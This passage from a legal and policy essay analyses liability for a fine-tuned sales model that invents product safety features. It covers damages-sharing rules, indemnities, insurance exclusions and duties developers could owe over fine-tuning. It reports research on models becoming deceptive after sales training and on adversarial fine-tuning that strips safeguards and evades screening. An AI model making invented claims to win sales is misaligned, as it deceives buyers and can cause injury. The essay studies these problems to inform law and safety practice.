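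A mixed rule may not help the buyer. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages*, a company more than 50% at fault generally owes the whole award. Only the retailer meets that test, and it has no money. A court can reallocate an uncollectible share, but Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* reports that courts can't use the general reallocation rule to make a severally liable company pay more than its own share. In an ordinary negligence case, the buyer would probably collect $400,000.

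Minnesota has a separate rule for product claims. If a company in the chain of manufacture and distribution can't pay, the others in the chain cover its share. The buyer could argue that this rule makes the developer and the marketing firm cover the missing $600,000. They would reply that the retailer isn't in the model's chain because it used the model but never sold it.

California's *Civil Code section 1431.2* divides damages by type. Each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, while liability for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, remains joint. If $600,000 of the buyer's damages were economic, the buyer would collect all of that plus 40% of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $760,000. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020) notes that some California courts keep full joint liability for companies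 in a defective product's chain of distribution, though others have disagreed.

Contribution rules also vary. Many states adopted some or all of an older model law. It divides the loss equally among the companies, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*. If a court also split the insolvent retailer's share equally, the developer would pay $500,000 even though it bore 10% of the fault. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, Alabama generally allows no contribution, so the developer could pay all the damages without recovering anything from the other companies.

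| Rule | Buyer collects | Developer pays | Marketing firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| California, with $600,000 in economic damages | $760,000 | $190,000 | $570,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share split by fault | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Joint and several, loss split equally | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, no contribution, buyer collects from developer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

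An early settlement can cost the buyer more than it seems to. Suppose the developer settles for $50,000 before trial. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, the buyer gives up the developer's whole share of the damages, including any part of the retailer's share that the developer would have had to cover, for a total of $250,000. The buyer receives $800,000, made up of the settlement and $750,000 from the marketing firm. Other states subtract only the money the developer paid. In those with joint liability, the marketing firm could owe $950,000, with no right to contribution from the developer. A buyer who suspects that the retailer is insolvent therefore has reason to check the state's rule before settling with anyone.

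EU law is more favourable to the buyer. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer owes no less when a third party also contributed to the damage. If every liable company is insolvent, a member state may, but need not, compensate the buyer through a national scheme.

### Adding an indemnity

Contribution divides a loss among companies that share the fault, while an indemnity moves the loss from one company to another. Suppose the marketing firm has promised to indemnify the developer against any claim involving the fine-tuned model. Under joint and several liability, the developer can recover its $250,000 from the firm, which ends up paying the full $1 million. In a several-only state, the firm would pay $400,000. The indemnity doesn't change how much the buyer collects in either case.

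The firm's indemnity protects the developer only up to the amount the firm can pay. If the damages are $1 million and the firm's assets and insurance come to $600,000, the developer has to pay the other $400,000 under joint and several liability, with or without the indemnity.

Courts in many states won't read an indemnity as covering the developer's own negligence unless the contract makes this clear. The developer's 10% share reflects its own fault, so a vague clause might leave it paying some or all of its $250,000.

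A contract between the companies doesn't bind the buyer, even if it includes an indemnity, liability cap or disclaimer. The buyer can still sue the developer for its full liability, and the companies can then dispute who reimburses whom.

In the silicone version, the retailer needs a contract more than the developer does. If the retailer refunds $600,000 to the buyers, it probably can't get contribution from the marketing firm. Contribution requires both companies to be liable for the same harm, and the economic-loss rule usually protects the firm from the buyers' tort claims. Many states require a manufacturer to indemnify an innocent retailer for a defective product, but a retailer that published an unchecked claim isn't clearly innocent. The retailer should ask the firm for a written warranty that the model won't invent product features, with an indemnity if it does.

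### What developers' terms provide

A developer that hosts its model can shift losses to its customers by contract, as OpenAI does in its services agreement of May 2025. The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for checking whether outputs are accurate. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application or content. A marketing firm that fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's servers would probably owe this indemnity for the battery fire.

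The agreement also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. If the firm had paid $5,000 in fees, it could owe OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars in indemnity but recover at most $5,000 on its own contract claim, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or worse. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a machine-generated summary, indicates that a version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month limit. The firm could argue that the limit doesn't apply to a claim for contribution, because the limit covers liability "under the agreement" and contribution comes from tort law.

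OpenAI also indemnifies its customers, but against a different risk. Its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, cover claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity would help a retailer sued over a pitch that contained a rival's text, but not one sued over a pitch that included a made-up safety feature. It has several exceptions, including one for outputs the customer has modified. xAI also indemnifies customers against intellectual-property claims, and a clause that ConductAtlas quotes makes the indemnity their only remedy for such claims.

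OpenAI offers US federal agencies better terms. Their version of the agreement, approved in April 2026, drops the customer's indemnity and lifts the liability limit for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. Federal law generally stops agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so dropping the indemnity reflects more than their bargaining power. A small marketing firm probably won't get the same terms.

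The two open-weight models in El and Zou's experiment come with different licences. Both disclaim warranties and most of the developer's liability to the user, but they treat outsiders' claims differently:

- **Llama 3.1** comes under Meta's own licence, which requires users to indemnify Meta against outsiders' claims related to their use or distribution of the model. Meta's rules also ban using it to deceive people intentionally. The marketing firm didn't intend the false promise, so it probably didn't break that rule, but it would owe the indemnity anyway.
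- **Qwen3** comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of banned uses and no general indemnity. However, a firm that offers its own customers a warranty must protect the model's contributors from claims that result from it. A marketing firm that promised the retailer accurate pitches could therefore owe Alibaba, Qwen's developer, an indemnity.

Under EU law, a small software company can agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement if the software company's component makes the larger product defective. A large developer can't use this protection.

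### Insurance for the missing share

The retailer's insolvency would matter much less if a solvent insurer covered the claim. Many businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which normally pays claims for bodily injury. A $1 million policy could cover the retailer's $600,000 share.

Insurers can now exclude this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, which includes a language model used for sales (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions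 for Generative AI Exposures*).

The retailer could still argue that the battery, not the AI, caused the injury. But the exclusion covers harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase many courts read broadly, and the buyer's own case depends on having relied on the model's promise. Stronger proof that the pitch caused the injury would therefore also make it easier for the insurer to refuse to pay.

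A campaign with this exclusion might also have to pay for its own defence against the councillor, because personal and advertising injury usually includes defamation. The exclusion makes little difference to the silicone buyers, since general liability policies don't usually cover claims that a product is merely worth less than its price.

It isn't clear how many policies contain the exclusions. In April, the Intelligence Council (2026) reported in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* that at least six major insurers had filed their own AI exclusions with state regulators. By July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, was seeing more filings to use Verisk's forms. But a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption but didn't yet know what each insurer would do.

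Other policies may fill part of the gap. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists policies that could cover some AI losses, including cyber insurance and technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a technology company's services. Errors-and-omissions insurance suits the marketing firm, but these policies commonly exclude bodily injury, so the firm could have two policies and still have no cover for the fire. Fenwick, a law firm, describes a wider move from policies that don't mention AI to policies with express AI terms, which more often exclude cover than grant it.

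A market for separate AI cover is also developing. According to the Intelligence Council, two underwriting agencies at Lloyd's of London were insuring risks that the other companies had dropped. Armilla, which launched a policy through Lloyd's in 2025, covers losses when a model performs worse than expected. That kind of policy might not cover a sales model that had invented safety features at the same rate since delivery. Before buying such a policy, the marketing firm should ask whether it covers bodily injury and which test determines the expected level of accuracy.

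### When the developer is out of reach

American businesses increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers can be hard to sue in the United States. A state's courts generally have power over a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim relates to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey couldn't sue a British manufacturer there, even though the company had sold machines across the country through an American distributor. A developer that releases free weights worldwide could argue that it didn't target any particular state.

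Contribution claims face the same obstacle. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), a Taiwanese maker of tyre tubes was sued in California over a motorcycle accident and tried to recover its losses from the Japanese company that had made the valve. The Supreme Court ruled that California's courts couldn't hear that claim. An American marketing firm would have a somewhat stronger case, because both companies in *Asahi* were foreign and California had little interest in their dispute.

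A claimant who wins may still not collect damages, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. Alibaba has business and assets in the United States that a successful claimant could pursue, but a smaller laboratory may have neither.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act does not count the fault of anyone outside the suit, so the absent developer's share would drop out. If the marketing firm and the retailer kept the same relative blame, their shares would rise to about 33% and 67%. Because the retailer is insolvent, the firm would owe the full $1 million. Florida has several-only liability and lets a jury assign fault to an absent company, so the buyer there would collect only the firm's $300,000.

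A marketing firm in a state with joint liability therefore takes on extra risk when it chooses a base model from a developer it can't sue. If it chose an American open-weight model, it might recover a contribution from the developer, depending on the licence. The firm could charge more to cover the extra risk or buy more insurance, although the new exclusions make that insurance harder to get.

### Should one company cover another's share?

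One argument for joint liability is that it encourages developers and deployers to work together, since correcting a model may take both (Kretschmer et al., 2023, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*). For the same reason, the paper proposes barring developers from using contracts to shift the duty to correct unlawful outputs onto deployers.

They favour joint liability only for systems that keep changing after release, when the danger comes from how people use or manipulate the data. A sales model that the developer hosts and continually retrains on shoppers' choices fits this description well. For open models, they would place liability first on whoever adapts the model, which here means the marketing firm.

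That distinction makes sense because companies can't cooperate without some contact. If an open-weight developer never hears about the marketing firm's training, making the developer pay the firm's share of the damages would do little to improve that training.

The other argument for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the missing $600,000. According to Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, the traditional reason for making a company bear it instead of the victim is that leaving an innocent person uncompensated is more unfair than making a defendant pay more than its small share of the fault.

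California voters rejected part of this reasoning in 1986. In findings now in *Civil Code section 1431.1*, they called joint and several liability "the deep pocket rule" and complained that claimants sued wealthy defendants with little connection to the harm. The developer is an obvious target for such suits. Under that rule, if the marketing firm were also insolvent, the developer would pay the full $1 million despite bearing only 10% of the fault, in effect insuring companies whose finances it had never seen.

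Tennessee's Supreme Court, quoted in testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011), made a related objection. It reasoned that once a state reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to the claimant's own fault, making a defendant pay more than its share is inconsistent. The argument is stronger when the claimant was also careless, and the model statute handles that situation by making a careless claimant bear part of the uncollectible share too. If the jury finds that the buyer did nothing wrong, it is harder to justify making the buyer absorb $600,000 while two companies at fault pay none of it.

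Economic theory offers another way to divide the loss. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a developer that can pay to make its system more accurate and a user who can pay to check the output. The user can't see how much the developer invested. Making the user liable gives the user the right incentive to check, but removes the developer's reason to invest. In the model, user liability is better only if it leads the user to check, and developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary.

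Their model has no fine-tuner, so it can't settle the phone case. But it supports keeping some liability on both the retailer and the marketing firm, because the retailer can check a pitch but can't easily see how carefully the firm trained the language model.

Hay and Spier, whose earlier work De Chiara and colleagues also discuss, found that it may be desirable to make manufacturers cover only what users can't pay. Under such a rule, the retailer would pay as much of its $600,000 as it could, and the other two companies would pay only the shortfall. This would protect the buyer without letting a solvent retailer shift its liability to its suppliers. A legislature could reasonably cap what an open-weight developer with no connection to the marketing firm pays toward the shortfall, though the buyer would then depend on insurance for anything above the cap.

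## What duties developers could owe over fine-tuning

A duty over fine-tuning would require the developer to act before anyone suffers a loss, by guarding against what customers' training might do to its model. Rules on shared damages apply only after a loss. A regulator could enforce such a duty with fines, or a court could treat it as part of the reasonable care that negligence law requires.

The possible duties range from giving a short warning to refusing to release the weights. The marketing firm in the phone case used open weights, so a duty to monitor customers' training would have made no difference there.

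### Warning customers

The lightest duty is to warn customers that training a model to win sales can make it invent claims. American common law may already require this, but a statute could settle the question and specify what the warning must contain. A useful warning would give the base model's rate of false claims under an ordinary sales prompt, list the kinds of training known to raise that rate, and recommend that a person check every claimed safety feature before publication.

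With that warning, the marketing firm could not have claimed ignorance, and a careful firm would have tested its model. The retailer might never have seen the warning, because it dealt only with the firm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a similar problem with food additives. American law requires an additive's manufacturer to label it with directions that keep food producers within its safety limits. A statute on AI could also require the fine-tuner to pass the developer's warning on to the deployer.

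A warning is easy to write, although the testing behind it takes more work. The main danger is that developers will warn about everything to protect themselves. Most already say that their models make mistakes, but a marketing firm learns nothing about sales training from that.

A warning on the download page works for open-weight models, though other people may repost the weights without it.

The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build on them, and the EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for it. The form covers matters such as the model's design, training and intended uses, but not how truthful the model stays after further training. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, so the developer in the phone case might not owe even this documentation.

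### Supplying honesty tests

A developer could publish a test that can show whether fine-tuning has made its model deceptive, rather than only warning that it might. The test could include a few hundred product descriptions with important details left out, a program that flags unsupported claims, and the base model's score. A marketing firm would run the same test after fine-tuning the model and compare the results.

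In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 drafts the fine-tuned model wrote for the battery case included a promise of an automatic cut-off. At that rate, a sample of 50 drafts has a 95% chance of including the promise. A developer's general test wouldn't include the battery case, so the firm would have to add its client's products to the test.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, advises them to set up tests before training to check whether the new model is better than the base model. But the customer decides what counts as better, so a marketing firm could follow this advice by measuring only sales. OpenAI also scheduled its own testing platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and recommended that customers move to a tool called Promptfoo.

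*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and finds that safety measurements become less consistent after fine-tuning. A firm that tests one version once could get a reassuring result by luck, so it should repeat the test on the exact version it plans to deliver.

The developer pays only once to write the test, and every customer can reuse it. A dishonest firm could train its model to pass the published questions, so the developer would have to replace them from time to time.

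A developer could publish a test alongside open weights, but it can't force people who download the weights to run the test. A duty to publish one would still help an injured buyer, because a firm that skipped a free, ready-made test would have little defence in a negligence case.

### Screening hosted jobs

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can inspect each job. OpenAI's service flagged and rejected El and Zou's election job because of its subject, but accepted their sales job. They warn that developers may overlook misalignment in areas other than elections.

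The refusal shows that a developer can screen jobs by topic, but not that it can screen them for honesty. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar customers from generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so an honest campaign would presumably have been refused too. A developer can't refuse every sales job, because selling is one of the main reasons businesses buy its models.

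Other checks look at content. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. As of March 2025, Microsoft's Azure service screened customers' training data and, after training, held simulated conversations with the new model to see whether it produced harmful content. The harm types in Microsoft's sample rejection message are hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence, none of which would appear in records of which phone-case pitch shoppers preferred.

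Developers could screen sales jobs better by examining the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer writes a "grader", a program that scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. The grader can measure accuracy, style, safety or anything else the customer chooses. If the marketing firm's grader counted only sales, the developer could insist on a penalty for unsupported claims before accepting the job, without having to judge individual pitches. This check is less useful when the customer uploads a file of winning pitches, because there is no grader to read and the developer would need the product descriptions to spot a false claim.

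Automated screening still misses many harmful fine-tuning jobs. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tests an AI auditor on jobs that deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The auditor caught 56.2% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. If 100 of a developer's 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch about 56 and also flag 99 harmless ones. Subtle damage that the customer didn't intend, like the damage the marketing firm caused, remained hard to detect.

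Screening also requires the developer to examine its customers' data, and Williams and colleagues warn that a legal duty to screen could encourage widespread surveillance. Without screening, though, a hosted model offers little more protection than an open one. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, argued in January 2024 that when customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risk is much closer to that of an open model than the policy debate assumed.

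A screening duty would cover less and less of the market if hosted services keep closing. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, by contrast, told current customers in February 2026 that they could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on its platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

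OpenAI's notice doesn't mention liability. But if a screening duty became expensive, other developers might close their fine-tuning services too, and some of their customers would move to open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune without screening.

### Testing the effects of bad training before release

Before any customer submits a fine-tuning job, a developer could train a copy of its model on a badly chosen reward, such as one that counts only sales, and measure how the copy's honesty changes.

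In the phone case, this could have shown before release that the base model starts inventing safety features when it is optimized for sales. The developer could then have published a specific warning or improved the model. The result wouldn't predict the marketing firm's model exactly, since the firm used different records and settings.

Testing small models takes little computing, as El and Zou's experiments showed. Deciding what to test is harder, because customers can train a general-purpose model in countless ways. A duty to test would therefore have to name a few kinds of training. Training for sales, votes and online engagement would be sensible choices, because research has already linked all three to false claims.

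Williams and colleagues report that, when assessing other dangers, some developers already experiment with modifications to their own models and leave a safety margin, or "buffer". Developers could do the same for honesty. If sales training typically raises the rate of false claims by half, a developer could require the base model's rate to be a third lower than the highest rate it would accept in the finished product.

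A duty to test is most valuable for open weights, because the developer can't recall them after release. It would also ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing, because skipping a required test would carry its own penalty.

### Making safeguards harder to train away

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model until the safeguard is harder to remove. In another, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, so later fine-tuners have less to uncover.

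Neither approach is reliable enough yet to serve as a fixed legal standard. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed models' safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving their abilities. Defences that work against one training method have often failed when the method or its settings changed.

Honesty is also harder to protect from fine-tuning than a refusal to explain nerve gas. A developer can leave much of the chemistry out of the training data. But a model has to know what an overheating cut-off is to describe products that have one, so the developer can't remove that knowledge to stop the model from claiming that other products have one too.

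A developer that hosts fine-tuning can also limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. El and Zou cite research in which such a limit reduced misalignment but also made the model perform worse. A marketing firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model itself could leave the limit out.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to make their safety measures robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model, but only for models with systemic risk. One of the risks the code covers is harmful manipulation of large populations, which comes close to the case of a model optimized for votes. However, the AI Act presumes systemic risk only when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about six times the figure for Qwen3-8B and 14 times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The commitment also fits poorly when a marketing firm damages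 a model's honesty by accident, since the firm isn't attacking the model.

For now, a duty to disclose how well safeguards held up in testing would be more realistic than a duty to make them survive fine-tuning. With that information, the marketing firm could have chosen a base model with more durable safeguards, although a court couldn't assume that one existed.

### Restricting uses or withholding the weights

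The strictest duties would require developers to forbid certain kinds of fine-tuning or to stop releasing weights. Licence terms already shift some losses onto customers, but a ban works only as far as the developer can enforce it. OpenAI could stop an election campaign's fine-tuning job on its own servers, whereas a developer that bans campaign training in an open licence may never learn that someone broke the rule.

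OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* also endorses a federal bill that would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Because the bill covers only knowing distribution, it would not apply to a campaign that believed a statistic its model had invented. A ban on training models for campaigns would prevent more of these errors, but it would also prevent a great deal of honest campaigning.

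Withholding the weights would have kept the marketing firm from training this base model, but not from choosing another. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, many of which seem to be modified versions of earlier ones. A duty to withhold the weights of new models would leave all of those available, and it would keep small firms and researchers from adapting and inspecting new models without a large company's permission. That might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it's out of proportion to false claims about phone cases, even dangerous claims, when a retailer can check a pitch against the product description.

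### Regulating developers or fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate fine-tuners directly, require developers to reduce the risks of other people's fine-tuning, or pass no new rules and rely on tort law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let a regulator act against whoever made the model dangerous. But there are thousands of fine-tuners, from individuals to multinationals, and many would struggle with the paperwork. Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A fine-tuner may also know too little about the base model to notice which safeguards fine-tuning has weakened.

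Williams and colleagues therefore prefer to start with developers, who are fewer and better resourced than fine-tuners. They want governments to issue guidance for both groups now, and to include duties over downstream modification in any regulation of developers. They admit that this could leave a regulator unable to act against a reckless fine-tuner. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the developer to do.

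They would add duties for fine-tuners later if modified models caused enough harm. These duties would apply only if the base model was already regulated and the fine-tuner either knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The fine-tuner would have to register, then show that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

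The marketing firm would probably escape these duties, because governments are unlikely to regulate a base model with eight billion weights as one of the most powerful. The reasons for starting with developers are also weaker here, because the firm chose the reward and holds the trained model. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with graver dangers, such as help with weapons, where waiting for a fine-tuner to make a mistake would risk far more harm.

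Their comparisons with other industries are easier to apply to the phone case:

- **Medicines.** A company that makes a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, the maker of an approved drug can make minor changes by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones. The equivalent for a sales model would be a requirement to show that it makes no more false claims than its base model.
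- **Aviation.** A company that fits new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. This is a good precedent for testing a fine-tuned model outside its main task, since Wei and colleagues found that courtroom training also increased fabrication in house sales.
- **Chemicals and food.** Sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they supplied in turn.

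Prior approval would be excessive for most fine-tuned models, because no regulator could examine hundreds of thousands of them. Checking buyers makes more sense for explosives than for sales copy. The food rule is the most useful for the phone case, because it costs little and would let an injured buyer find out which base model the marketing firm used. An open-weight developer couldn't identify everyone who downloads its model, but the marketing firm could easily record where it got the model and who its customer was.

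### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economics offers another way to choose between these duties. Guido Calabresi, later the judge in *Zuchowicz*, argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

In the phone case, which party is best placed to act depends on the precaution. Suppose 200 marketing firms fine-tune the same base model for sales. If each firm wrote its own honesty test for $5,000, the total cost would be $1 million, whereas the developer could write one test for $50,000 and share it. But each firm has its own fine-tuned weights, so it can best run the test. The retailer has the product description, so it can most cheaply catch a false promise in a particular pitch.

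If the law had to choose just one of the three, the retailer would be a reasonable choice if it sold a few dozen products. It would be a worse choice if it published thousands of pitches a day, because a filter built into the model's software would cost less than having people read them all.

The law can hold more than one party liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to do too little to prevent it. The book objects that, under current law, the person who approves an AI system's final step can be liable while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. In the phone case, the employee who clicked "publish" would be liable, but the firm that trained the model to sell would not.

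### How a weak rule for fine-tuners can backfire

Placing a duty on the fine-tuner alone can make a product less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show using game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

In the simplest version, one developer and one fine-tuner share the revenue from a product. The developer moves first and raises the model's safety from zero to a level β₀. The fine-tuner then raises it further, to β₁, or leaves it alone. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Both companies try to maximise their own profit, and if either one walks away, both get nothing. Their profits are:

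Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Fine-tuner: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly.

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.50.

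Now suppose a regulator requires the fine-tuner to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop investing in safety, since it knows that the fine-tuner has to reach 0.40 regardless. The fine-tuner does all the safety work because it still makes a small profit, and safety falls to 0.40. The developer loses some revenue but saves all of its safety costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20.

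| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Fine-tuner 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.50, fine-tuner 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 for the fine-tuner changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety instead of raising it. The drop can be much smaller if the companies can renegotiate their shares. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

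Rules for both the developer and the fine-tuner produce the best result in the table, with higher profits and a safer product. The companies couldn't achieve this with an unenforceable promise, because once the developer had invested, the fine-tuner would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask to be regulated.

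The example supports duties for both companies, but it fits the phone case poorly. The fine-tuner in this game can only add safety, whereas the marketing firm's training made the model less truthful. The game also assumes that safer products earn more, but if shoppers can't tell that a pitch is false, an honest model may earn less than a deceptive one. And if an open-weight developer earns nothing from the marketing firm's model, a weak rule for the firm gives the developer no new reason to cut back on safety. That danger is more realistic when the developer hosts the fine-tuning and earns money from the finished model.

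The backfiring effect may also depend on how economists model the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms, negotiates a fee with each, and can reduce errors by collecting more training data. In this model, minimum safety levels for either the developer or the firms increase investment in safety, and weak rules don't backfire. But strict rules reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

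Tsoy still finds a reason to regulate developers, which may invest too little in safety because their fees don't fully compensate them for the benefits to every firm that uses the model. Competition generally pushes those downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. For that result, Tsoy assumes that errors cost the firms money through penalties or a damaged reputation, but a marketing firm whose false claims nobody notices doesn't face that cost.

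### Objections to these duties

Developers can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. This is a good argument against requiring developers to prevent every harmful modification, but a weak one against requiring them to test the effects of sales training, because writing advertisements is one of the most obvious commercial uses of a language model. Legislators could limit the testing duty to listed kinds of training and add to the list as new evidence appears.

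A more serious concern is that developers would have to stop releasing weights openly if they owed duties they could meet only by controlling every copy. The companies with the largest hosted services would then gain the most. But a developer can check the effects of bad training before release, and publish a warning and an honesty test, without controlling what happens later. These duties could also be lighter for a university group that gives its model away than for a company that releases weights to attract paying customers. The group might only have to report its test results.

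Another objection is that these duties are unfair to the developer, because the marketing firm chose to reward sales, the retailer kept the profits, and an open-weight developer may have earned nothing from either. This is a strong reason to make the firm and the retailer bear most of the damages, and not to make the developer pay whenever a customer's training goes wrong, but a much weaker reason to excuse the developer from inexpensive precautions that would help hundreds of firms at once. The objection is also weaker for a developer that hosts the training, because it charges for the service.

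Fine-tuners and deployers might also become less careful if they expect the developer to protect them. A marketing firm could treat the developer's good test results as a guarantee and skip its own test. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a rule that applies only to the developer doesn't have this effect. The fine-tuner adds 0.25 to the model's safety with or without the rule. But that result follows from their cost formula, in which a safer base model doesn't reduce the value of further work, and a busy firm may think that it does.

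The law can limit this problem by keeping the firm and the retailer fully responsible for their own carelessness, whatever the developer has done. The developer should also state which kinds of training its tests covered, so that a firm using a different reward can't reasonably rely on those tests.
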